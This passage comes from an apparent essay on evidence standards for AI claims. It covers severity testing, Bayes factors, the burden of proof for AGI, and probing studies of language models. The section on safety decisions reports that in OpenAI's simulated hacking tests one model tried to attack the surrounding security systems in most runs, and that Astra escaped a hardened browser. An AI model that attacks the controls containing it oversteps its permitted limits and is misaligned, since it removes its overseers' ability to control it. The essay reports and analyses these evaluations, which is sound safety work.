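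A better pair of claims for the 400 items would be "the model solves at least 65% of problems of this kind that it has not seen" and its denial. Exactly one of them is true, and a researcher can list the ways in which the first could be false. Which one to accept by default is a separate question about the burden of proof. This pair no longer mentions general intelligence, so reaching that conclusion would require further claims, each with its own test.

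### The Bayesian objection

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree with Popper and Mayo that severity matters but think that Mayo has defined it badly. They are Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as data come in. Their measure of evidence is the Bayes factor,

BF₁₀ = p(x | H₁) / p(x | H₀),

which is how much more probable the data x are under one hypothesis than under a named competitor.

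They object that Mayo leaves out what Popper valued most, the riskiness of a prediction. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one theory predicts that it will rain on three days next month, and another that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. If both predictions come true, the second theory's success is much more impressive, since there are 4,060 ways to choose three days from a 30-day month.

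Van Dongen and colleagues argue that the severity of a test depends on how specific the hypotheses are and how sharply their predictions differ. They illustrate this with two imaginary treatments for traumatised veterans. Under a vague hypothesis, the success rate is between 0 and 50% for one treatment and between 50% and 100% for the other. Under a specific hypothesis, the ranges are 20% to 30% and 70% to 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model in which all success rates are equally likely. When 5 of 20 patients recover under one treatment and 15 of 20 under the other, the Bayes factor is 16.5 for the specific hypothesis and 3.9 for the vague one. With the same proportions but only four patients per treatment, the Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis is still 4.4, higher than that for the vague one with five times as many patients. If the results had fallen outside its narrow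 ranges, the specific hypothesis would quickly have lost support.

The same approach exposes a weakness of Mayo's measure, which is that a researcher who only wanted high severity could get it by claiming very little. In the case of the 400 items, suppose every true accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. The claim that the accuracy is above 25% rules out only a quarter of the possibilities, so its Bayes factor cannot exceed 1.33, however well the model does. The claim that it lies between 65% and 75% rules out nine tenths of them, and a score of 70% gives it a Bayes factor of nearly 10, the highest it could get. Mayo's severity ranks the two claims the other way round, at practically 1 for "above 25%" and slightly lower for the narrower claim.

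Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test. This is a good answer to the idea that specific predictions are enough. A model that had memorised the items might also score between 65% and 75%, so a score in that range would do little to show that the model solves new problems, however specific the prediction. But her answer doesn't remove the weakness that severity measures how well a researcher has tested a claim, not whether the claim was worth testing, so a researcher needs a specific claim as well as a severe test of it.

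Van Dongen and colleagues raise another objection, that Mayo's measure of severity leaves out context, using an example from her own work. A plant discharges cooling water that should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, even though an average of 152 would then call for immediate action.

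Mayo answers that inferring a temperature above 153 from such a reading means using a method that is wrong 84% of the time, whatever the normal temperature is. She would suspect the thermometer if a reading were some 50 standard errors above normal. She also separates the evidence from the decision about what to do. Her formula supports this separation, because it gives "153 or below" a severity of 0.84, which is too low for the reading to be good evidence of that claim either. The data therefore don't rule out an emergency, and that may be reason enough to act.

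The same issue can arise with a benchmark score. If all earlier models had scored 25% on the 400 items, a score of 70% would be very surprising, but the surprise would not make it better evidence that the true accuracy exceeds 72%. After such a large jump, the researcher should also check for leaked items, as Mayo would check the thermometer.

In simple cases, the two schools often arrive at similar numbers. For a Bayesian who starts with all accuracies equally likely, a score of 280 out of 400 makes it about 98% probable that the true accuracy exceeds 65%, which is almost the same as the severity. Mayo notes that such matches occur. But severity describes how the test would behave, while the Bayesian probability describes a belief about the model.

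Severity and the Bayes factor diverge when the way a researcher collected the data made a favourable result likely. Suppose someone compares two equally good models and keeps adding items until one of them leads by two standard errors. With unlimited items, one model is certain to reach that lead eventually. Mayo holds that this ruins the evidence, because the method would have found a difference whether or not there was one. The Bayes factor does not depend on the stopping rule. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this and write that the Bayesian evaluation "stays the same regardless of whether the test has been conducted in a severe" way or not.

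They deal with such errors at the planning stage, when a Bayesian can calculate how often a design would produce misleading evidence. In one of their examples, researchers compare two groups of 36 people and look for a moderate effect. If the effect is real, the test has a 9.6% probability of favouring the hypothesis of no effect, and it will most likely be inconclusive. With 190 people in each group, the probability of misleading evidence drops to 1% or less. In their Bayesian version of Mayo's principle, data are evidence for a claim "if and only if" the Bayes factor is high enough and the test was unlikely to produce misleading evidence for the claim if its competitor were true.

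Mayo replied in 2025 that they can't claim both that only the Bayes factor counts once the data are in and that having evidence depends on the quality of the design. She adds that their restatement considers the probability of error only under the named competing hypothesis, when it should consider every way the claim could be false. She suggests that they report severity alongside the Bayes factor, even if only in words.

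Mayo is right that van Dongen and colleagues are inconsistent, at least as they have worded their principle. They could fix this by treating severity only as advice for designing experiments, but then they could not object to a finished study with a poor design and a high Bayes factor. This matters to readers of AI research, who usually see only the finished study. Bayesians sometimes reply that a reader can give a suspicious claim a low prior probability. Mayo objects that the test of a believable claim can still be worthless. In practice, both sides need to know how the researcher arrived at the result, which is one argument for preregistration.

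Mayo's criticism of the swan example is less fair. Van Dongen and colleagues say that one white swan is enough when the alternative is that all swans are black, but they immediately add that it would be relatively uninformative if the alternative were that fewer than 80% are white. They meant that a researcher should choose the most plausible competing hypothesis, which for the 400 items would have been memorisation.

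### When the rival explanations are not fully known

In the accuracy example, the researcher could calculate an exact severity because the possible accuracies lie on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the hardest case to rule out is the one at the threshold. No such scale exists for the claim that a model reasons. That claim could be false because the model memorised the answers or matched keywords, because the marking was faulty, or for a reason nobody has thought of. Without a complete list of these alternatives, nobody can calculate the probability that the claim would have failed the test if it were false.

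Mayo applies severity beyond statistics. She names four errors that researchers need to rule out: mistaking noise for an effect, overstating the size of an effect, relying on a statistical model whose assumptions are false, and wrongly linking a measurement to a substantive claim. The last error can arise when researchers infer an ability from a score, an inference that a significance test does not justify. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that if a null hypothesis is too weak, the favoured claim is almost certain to pass. On this view, the way researchers word the alternatives can make a test less severe before anyone collects data. They cite *Severity and Crises in Science* by Claesen, Lakens, van Dongen and others (2022), which connects this problem with the crises of confidence in several sciences.

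Both sides of the Bayesian dispute use the same historical example, the observations of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. Van Dongen and colleagues present them as a contest between two theories with sharply different predictions, Einstein's and Newton's. Mayo describes a longer contest, in which physicists first had to show that light bends near the sun by more than the 0.87 seconds of arc that Newton's theory allowed, and then that gravity was the cause. Defenders of Newton proposed many other causes, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and other physicists refuted them one at a time. Comparing only Einstein's and Newton's theories would have left out these rival explanations. Physicists measured the effect precisely only in the 1960s, using radio observations of quasars.

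AI researchers can do the same by listing the known rival explanations and estimating how often each would produce the observed result. Each rival sets an upper limit on how severely the claim was tested, and the lowest of these limits applies. A single good rival is enough to show that a test was weak, but ruling out every known rival doesn't show that the severity is high, because an unknown one might easily produce the same result. If memorisation and keyword matching each allow a severity of up to 0.98, the researcher can report only that the severity is at most 0.98.

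We may be unable to establish even a limit. The figure of 0.6 for a memorising model was invented, and a real one would depend on the training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Undisclosed choices, such as reporting only the best of 30 prompts, cause the same problem, and Mayo counts them among the effects that can make severity impossible to assess.

Critics fairly object that severity can't be calculated for the claims people argue about most, but Bayesians face the same difficulty. To find how much a result should change the odds on a claim, they need the probability of that result if the claim is false, which also depends on all the rival claims, including unknown ones. Van Dongen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the claim with a named competitor, but their answer holds only relative to that competitor.

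Mayo considers the negative use of severity the most important. If a method had little chance of exposing a false claim, its result is not evidence for that claim. Applying this rule doesn't require an exact severity value or a complete list of rival explanations. The rule also allows researchers to pursue untested ideas, since Mayo accepts that exploratory research may aim only to find hypotheses worth testing later. A researcher with 280 correct answers and no check for memorisation can still propose that the model solves new problems, as long as the paper presents this as a hypothesis, not a result.

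## Deciding who bears the burden of proof

People often have to act on a claim about AI before anyone has tested it severely, so they need a default position that stands until someone produces good evidence against it. The burden of proof falls on whoever disputes the default. Researchers who assume that a model lacks an ability will sometimes overlook a real one, and those who assume that it has the ability will sometimes be wrong too. A better test can reduce both errors, but with a given test, guarding against one makes the other more likely. The choice of default therefore depends partly on which error would do more harm.

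### Scepticism as the default

Altmeyer and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim AGI, and they worry mainly about the harm from believing too much. They fear that industry will adopt AI too eagerly and that researchers will lose their legitimacy. They also appeal to "organized skepticism", one of four norms of science that Robert Merton formulated in 1942. Under this norm, scientists suspend judgement on a contribution until someone has scrutinised it impartially.

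Suspending judgement differs from believing the null hypothesis. Before anyone had checked the references in the Erdős case, a sceptic could fairly have said that nobody had shown that GPT-5 had solved the problems. The sceptic would have needed separate evidence to claim that GPT-5 had not solved them.

### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers who want to avoid hype often "underclaim" by implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are.

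A sound result about an old model can be over-interpreted as evidence about newer ones. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple algorithm could alter the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, so that they fooled many systems but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, halving the error. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

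Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with the same methods, scored 96%. Anyone who surveys such papers will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman expects reports of failure to go out of date unnoticed, because researchers try to reproduce successes on each new generation of models but rarely check whether earlier failures still occur.

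Other underclaims come from misunderstanding how a test works. Some test sets consist only of questions that a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a set built from them, however able it is, so the score is no evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. Similar models will also do badly. Because people disagree about the right answers to some language questions, someone could even build a set on which a careful person scores 0%. Bowman nevertheless found a paper that used results from a set built from a model's errors to claim that language models ignore negation.

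He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does harm too. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Society will also prepare badly for more capable systems if researchers deny the progress so far. This is plausible, but Bowman cites no study of how companies react to such criticism, and his examples don't show how common underclaiming is. He thinks hype is probably worst in corporate publicity and the media. His argument that the claim "the model can't do this" needs evidence doesn't depend on whether underclaiming is more common than hype.

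### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In their *Nature* comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject the sceptical default. They argue that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no individual person has, or a human way of thinking. They consider three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They conclude that the best models have reached the first two. In one 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the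 actual humans.

They argue for shifting the burden on grounds of fairness. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people infer each other's intelligence from behaviour alone, often on much weaker evidence than models now provide. On this argument, a sceptic who demands more evidence for a model's intelligence than for a person's has to justify the double standard.

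The philosopher Tim Maudlin offered a justification in a comment under the Daily Nous article. He argued that it matters what produced an answer, because a large enough look-up table could reply correctly to anything a person typed and nobody would call it intelligent. Similarly, he added, a shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but would look more closely if they knew that many people were making convincing fakes.

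Maudlin's point fits the earlier account of severity, because the same exam is a more severe test of a person than of a model. A person who doesn't understand the subject will probably fail a hard exam, but a model that doesn't understand it might still pass, because its training data contain far more text than anyone could read, possibly including the exam. So it isn't biased to ask for further evidence from the model. Maudlin goes further, and answered "No, of course not" when another reader asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him by themselves. On his view, a test of behaviour can't meet the burden of proof without evidence about how the system works.

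*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply published in Nature, sets an even harder standard. Vannacci argues that the known mechanism of language models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do. Establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour. This standard shares a flaw with the null hypothesis of Altmeyer and colleagues, because any program's workings fully account for its output, however intelligent the program is. By the same rule, a complete explanation of the brain would count against human intelligence.

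In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their reply in Nature. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI, which originally implied reliable performance in new situations. Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident. Equal scores can therefore hide a difference that matters in use. The study is weaker evidence against general intelligence, because many people are overconfident too.

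They also write that "even state-of-the-art systems" can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They cite two analyses from 2023 for this, the kind of citation Bowman warned about.

Part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means, and moving the burden of proof can't settle a disagreement between people who are asking different questions. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but call it biased to count tasks that need a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their conclusion to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.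 GPT-5 was not an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Why safety decisions reverse the default

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach this level. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

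OpenAI had only preliminary results, but it paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow development until it had the right safeguards. If OpenAI had followed Altmeyer and colleagues' default, it would have treated Astra as below the threshold until someone proved otherwise.

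A simple calculation explains the reversal. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a real danger, and A the cost of a false alarm. If precautions fully prevent the harm, they are worth taking when

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M).

If missing a danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should take precautions as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 1%. But a scientist who announced discoveries that each had a 1% probability of being real would almost always be wrong.

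False alarms have drawbacks, though. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The company also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems.

By then OpenAI was making the stronger claim that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. Because of possible contamination, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript code. Astra far outperformed the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two undisclosed flaws, which it could hardly have memorised. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

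This is much better evidence than OpenAI had in August, but the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments in the post cover a browser and an operating system. A scientific reviewer could reasonably ask for more targets, but a safety team that waited for them would be taking the risk the threshold is meant to prevent.

### Testing the claim that a model cannot do something

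If safety depends on a model lacking an ability, the developer needs a severe test of that lack. A failed attempt is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

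p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%, because a model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. When all n attempts fail and n is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
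| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In Mayo's terms, ten failures test the claim "it succeeds less than 26% of the time" with a severity of 0.95. They barely test the claim "it never succeeds", because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed all ten too. More attempts would lower the 26% bound, but never to zero.

Even a 3% bound on an attack's success rate may not be very reassuring, because at that rate an attacker who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

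The same arithmetic applies to claims about how a model behaves. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If Astra had the same tendency as GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no attempts in ten independent tests would be about 0.03% (0.44¹⁰). A few tests are therefore enough to show that Astra does this less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but showing that it does so less than 1% of the time would take about 300 tests with no attempts.

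All these bounds hold only for the prompts, tools and effort that the testers used. If a model fails 100 times because it lacks a tool, the attempts are not independent, and a user who supplies the tool may succeed at once. The model may also refuse a task it could do. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, so a tester who mistook refusals for inability would badly underestimate its ability. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with a special form of access, not the default public settings.

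The Chinese company DeepSeek has adopted a similar precaution. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company will switch off its online service's protections when it tests models it may offer for download. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without those protections, so a test with them on would not show what that person could do with it.

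### Letting the decision set the default

One compromise is to let the default depend on the decision at stake. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy does this for two ways of releasing the same model. DeepSeek may withhold a model's weights, the files others need to run it themselves, if it can't demonstrate a margin of safety against severe risks. Approval for the online service doesn't count as approval for download. The distinction makes sense because DeepSeek can restrict its own service later but can't recall files that people have copied.

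The burden of proof can also shift over time. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. After release, outsiders may have to prove that a system is dangerous. *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that an Anthropic representative told a British parliamentary committee the company would withdraw a model if British security agencies or the AI Security Institute presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Agencies with less access to the model than its developer may find such evidence hard to produce.

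The compromise works well when the decision is specific. Suppose a model has failed 100 independent attempts at a hacking task. A security firm can reasonably decide not to rely on it for that task. A developer can just as reasonably decide not to publish the weights, because attackers could try thousands of times with better tools. The two act on opposite assumptions about the model, but both can accept that its success rate was probably below 3% under the test conditions.

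Assigning the burden of proof works less well when the party that bears it also decides whether it has been met. A developer that wants to release a model can give little weight to a missed danger, or stop testing early. A critic who wants to block the release can demand proof that the risk is zero, which no number of tests can provide. To prevent both, someone, preferably not the developer, has to set the acceptable bound on the risk and the test conditions in advance.

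More than one decision depends on whether AGI has arrived. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that people who overestimate AI will give it trust and authority it doesn't deserve, and Bowman warns that people who underestimate it will be unprepared. A government could heed both warnings by refusing to let a model make important decisions alone while preparing for models that are more capable than the evidence so far shows. Neither policy would be evidence about whether the model has general intelligence.

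OpenAI's precautions in August were a reasonable response to uncertainty about Astra, and anyone who cited them as proof of its abilities would have been over-interpreting them. The undisclosed flaws that Astra found and exploited were evidence of what it could do, and that evidence would have been just as strong without the precautions.

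## Testing claims about what a model represents internally

Astra's hacking results don't show how the model works internally. To learn this about a model, researchers often study its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce while it processes text. Some treat patterns in these numbers as signs that the model understands the world. Their most common tool is the linear probe, a simple regression that uses the activations to predict a fact about the world, such as a city's location.

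### How a linear probe works

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 39,585 names of places, with the latitude and longitude of each.
2. They ran each name through the model and saved the activations of one layer, or stage of processing, at the end of the name. In the largest model, this gave 8,192 numbers per place.
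3. For some of the places, they fitted weights that turn these numbers into coordinates.
4. They used the weights to predict the coordinates of the remaining places.

Write A for the table of activations, with one row per place, and Y for the true coordinates. The fitted weights W are those that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the regression to fit chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers usually report how well the regression predicts the remaining places as R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Neither fitting nor testing the regression changes the model.

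A high R² shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that this does not imply that the model uses it.

### The map in Llama-2

They repeated the procedure for places in the United States and New York City, and for the death dates of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. The table gives R² for the smallest and largest models and, for the largest, an error measure explained below.

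| Dataset | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters | Error, normal split | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

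In the first version of the paper, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The paper went viral on X and, as Altmeyer and colleagues recount, immediately drew public criticism. The current version says more cautiously that the models have basic ingredients of a world model and that the question needs further investigation. Both versions make claims about world models, not AGI.

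Gurnee and Tegmark took seriously the rival explanation that the model represents only which country a place is in. If so, the regression could give each country a weight equal to its latitude and put every place at the centre of its country. The resulting map would look good, but its geography would come from the coordinates the researchers had supplied.

To test this, they left out all the places in one country when fitting the weights, then predicted where those places were. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured error as the share of predictions that lie closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below chance. The predictions tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee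 and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model had learned the relative positions, and acknowledge that it may have learned larger regions instead of countries. In New York, leaving out a borough brought the error close to chance. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error, but that test is easier because a regression can fill a gap between two neighbouring centuries.

In another check, a more flexible, nonlinear probe did hardly any better (0.926 for the world places), which suggests that the model represents the information linearly. Asking the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens (pieces of text) before the name made the predictions worse. The probes also mostly worked on kinds of places they had not been fitted on.

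None of these checks compared Llama-2 with an untrained network, a control that would show what result to expect without the claimed ability. This control matters because some of the names contain clues. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the name would not end with the state. But "Iowa" was still in the text, and even a network with random weights might pass some trace of it on to the end of the name.

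### An untrained network that predicts coordinates

Altmeyer and colleagues built an untrained network of their own and showed that a probe could read a rough world map from it. They took the places from Gurnee and Tegmark's file that lie in the top ten countries of the FIFA football ranking, 4,217 in all. Each place had ten features, including noisy versions of its coordinates, calculated as

0.5 × coordinate + 0.5 × ε,

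where ε is random noise from a normal distribution, N(0, 5). They added 490 features that were pure noise, passed all 500 through a layer of 400 neurons with random weights, and fitted a linear probe to the result. The probe used 3,374 places for fitting and predicted the other 843. The predictions, plotted on a map, landed roughly where they should. Altmeyer and colleagues admit that the fit "certainly is not perfect" but give no R².

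They argue that Llama-2 is a similar case. Its training data included Wikipedia, and so very probably included coordinates or information that correlates with them. A large enough random projection of such data will contain a usable map, so finding one should not be surprising.

But this experiment could hardly have failed, because the coordinates were among the inputs and the network only had to preserve the information in them. A regression can undo the halving, which leaves the true coordinate plus noise with a standard deviation of at most five degrees. Argentina and France, two of the ten countries, are about 60 degrees of longitude apart. If the longitudes of all the places had a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the noisy longitude alone would explain 25² / (25² + 5²), or 96%, of their variation.

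Llama-2 received only names, so any link between "Fenway Park" and Boston had to be in its weights. Coordinates in the training data are therefore not equivalent to coordinates in the input. They could explain how the model learned the map, but they aren't a reason to think it has no map. A fairer control would have been Llama-2 with random weights and the same names. Removing the noisy coordinates from the small network would also have been informative, but Altmeyer and colleagues report neither test.

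Two of their other examples have the same weakness. They applied principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few weighted sums, to the interest rates on American government bonds. The first two components closely tracked the average rate and the gap between long and short rates. They also trained a small neural network on the same rates to predict economic growth, and it contained both quantities. Both can be calculated directly from the inputs, so neither example resembles a model that produces a location from a name.

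### Inflation and birds

In their other main experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues used FOMC-RoBERTa, a trained language model whose input did not contain the answer. The model classifies sentences from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" or neutral. The researchers fitted probes to its activations to predict two measures of inflation and a range of bond yields, and found that later layers usually gave better predictions. For most indicators, the probes did better on average than a simple forecast from past values, but the difference was not significant.

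Altmeyer and colleagues then asked whether this pattern could mean that the model understood the economy. They reasoned that if it did, the probe should not react to sentences unrelated to prices. They tested the probe on ten sentences each about rising prices, falling prices, rising numbers of hawks and falling numbers of doves. One of the dove sentences warns of "drifting into dovelation territory". Compared with its prediction for random noise, the probe's typical prediction was higher for sentences about rising prices and lower for sentences about falling prices. The same happened with the bird sentences, though less strongly. They conclude that the results fit the view of language models as "parrots" that repeat patterns without understanding them.

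Altmeyer and colleagues chose the sentences in a way that undermines this comparison. They wrote five per category themselves and had ChatGPT generate more. Then they ran all of these through the inflation probe, sorted them by its prediction, and picked five more by hand from the sorted list. They don't say that they took the most extreme ones. But suppose they did, and that the probe's predictions for sentences about birds were random, each equally likely to fall above or below the noise baseline. If the five chosen hawk sentences were all above it, the median of the ten would be above it too, unless all five of the others fell below. The chance of the hawk median being above the baseline would be 31/32, or 97%, and the chance of getting the expected result for both hawks and doves would be about 94%. An experiment this likely to succeed when there is nothing to find is not the strong test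 that they demand of others.

Altmeyer, Liem and colleagues (2025) released the test sentences and the model's activations for them in *Software and data underlying the publication*, so anyone can repeat the analysis using only the five self-written sentences in each category. That is a small sample, but the probe was not used to choose it.

The baseline is also less informative than it looks. Altmeyer and colleagues averaged the probe's predictions over batches of 1,000 random inputs and repeated this 10,000 times. A linear probe's average prediction for noise centred on zero is its prediction for an input of zeros. If the activations were centred beforehand, as is usual with principal components, that is also its prediction for the average Federal Reserve sentence. The comparison therefore shows only that bird sentences differ from an average sentence about monetary policy. Sentences about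 a stable number of birds would have been a better baseline.

Even a genuine reaction to birds could be explained without concluding that the model lacks understanding. A linear probe outputs some level of inflation for any sentence, even one to which inflation doesn't apply. This probe was trained only on central bank language, in which the thing that rises or falls is usually a price or a rate, so it may have learned to detect the direction of change and nothing about prices. The model could still represent prices separately. The bird sentences also copy the Federal Reserve's phrasing and are full of "hawks" and "doves", words closely related to the labels the model had learned to assign.

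The untrained network refutes the general rule that a model must understand whatever a probe can read from it, even though this counterexample was easy to construct. The bird sentences illustrate that a probe can measure something other than what it is labeled as measuring, although they don't show how often this happens. Neither experiment is evidence against Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Llama-2 has a map, but they show that "understanding" does not follow from that finding.

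### Better designs and the claims they support

Researchers have developed several stronger designs. Each deals with a rival explanation that the simpler ones leave open, and each supports a different claim.

| Design | Rival explanation it addresses | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tested on new items | The regression fitted accidents in the data | The information can be read from the activations |
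| Control task | The probe could have learned any labels equally well | The activations favour this variable over arbitrary ones |
| Same model with random weights | The pattern comes from the input or the architecture | Training produced the pattern |
| Intervention on the activations | The pattern is there, but the model ignores it | The model's output depends on the pattern |
| Transfer to a new task | The pattern helps only with the task the model was trained on | The model applies the same structure elsewhere |

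John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Probes for grammar usually predict a word's part of speech. In the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could predict these labels only by memorising which word had which label. They defined "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both has low selectivity, and its success is weak evidence about what the model represents.

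Their design doesn't transfer directly to the world map, because each place name occurs only once and nobody could predict a random location for a new place. But a researcher could shuffle the countries instead, for example by moving all French places to where Peru is while keeping the distances between them the same. If a probe predicted this scrambled map as well as the real one, the activations would probably contain information about which country a place is in but not where that country is. If it did much worse, the real arrangement of the countries would have to be in the activations in some form. A control task can't show where that information came from, because even a network with random weights could have high selectivity if the input already contained the answer, as in the example with the noisy coordinates.

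### Structure in random networks

Researchers can check whether a pattern comes from training by applying the same method to the same kind of network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

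In a similar example from the paper, 300 film reviews were run through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the model's components correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The paper argues that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

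They propose a formal test. A researcher applies the method to B random networks and counts how many of them, k, score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

Comparing a trained network with 20 random networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, so the test need not take much computation. Researchers can randomise only part of the network to answer narrower questions, such as whether a pattern found in the trained network was already present in the representations of individual words.

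Most of the recent work on this problem concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction in the space of activations and most of the z are zero. Researchers hope that each direction, or "feature", corresponds to a concept that the model uses. A language model then writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it, and the description gets a score for how well it predicts where the feature is active.

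Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The automated descriptions of the SAE features scored similarly for both, particularly in the larger models. In a control that replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks apparently retained structure already in the text. Random weights transform a sum of features into another sum of features, which is also why the coordinates were preserved in Altmeyer and colleagues' untrained network.

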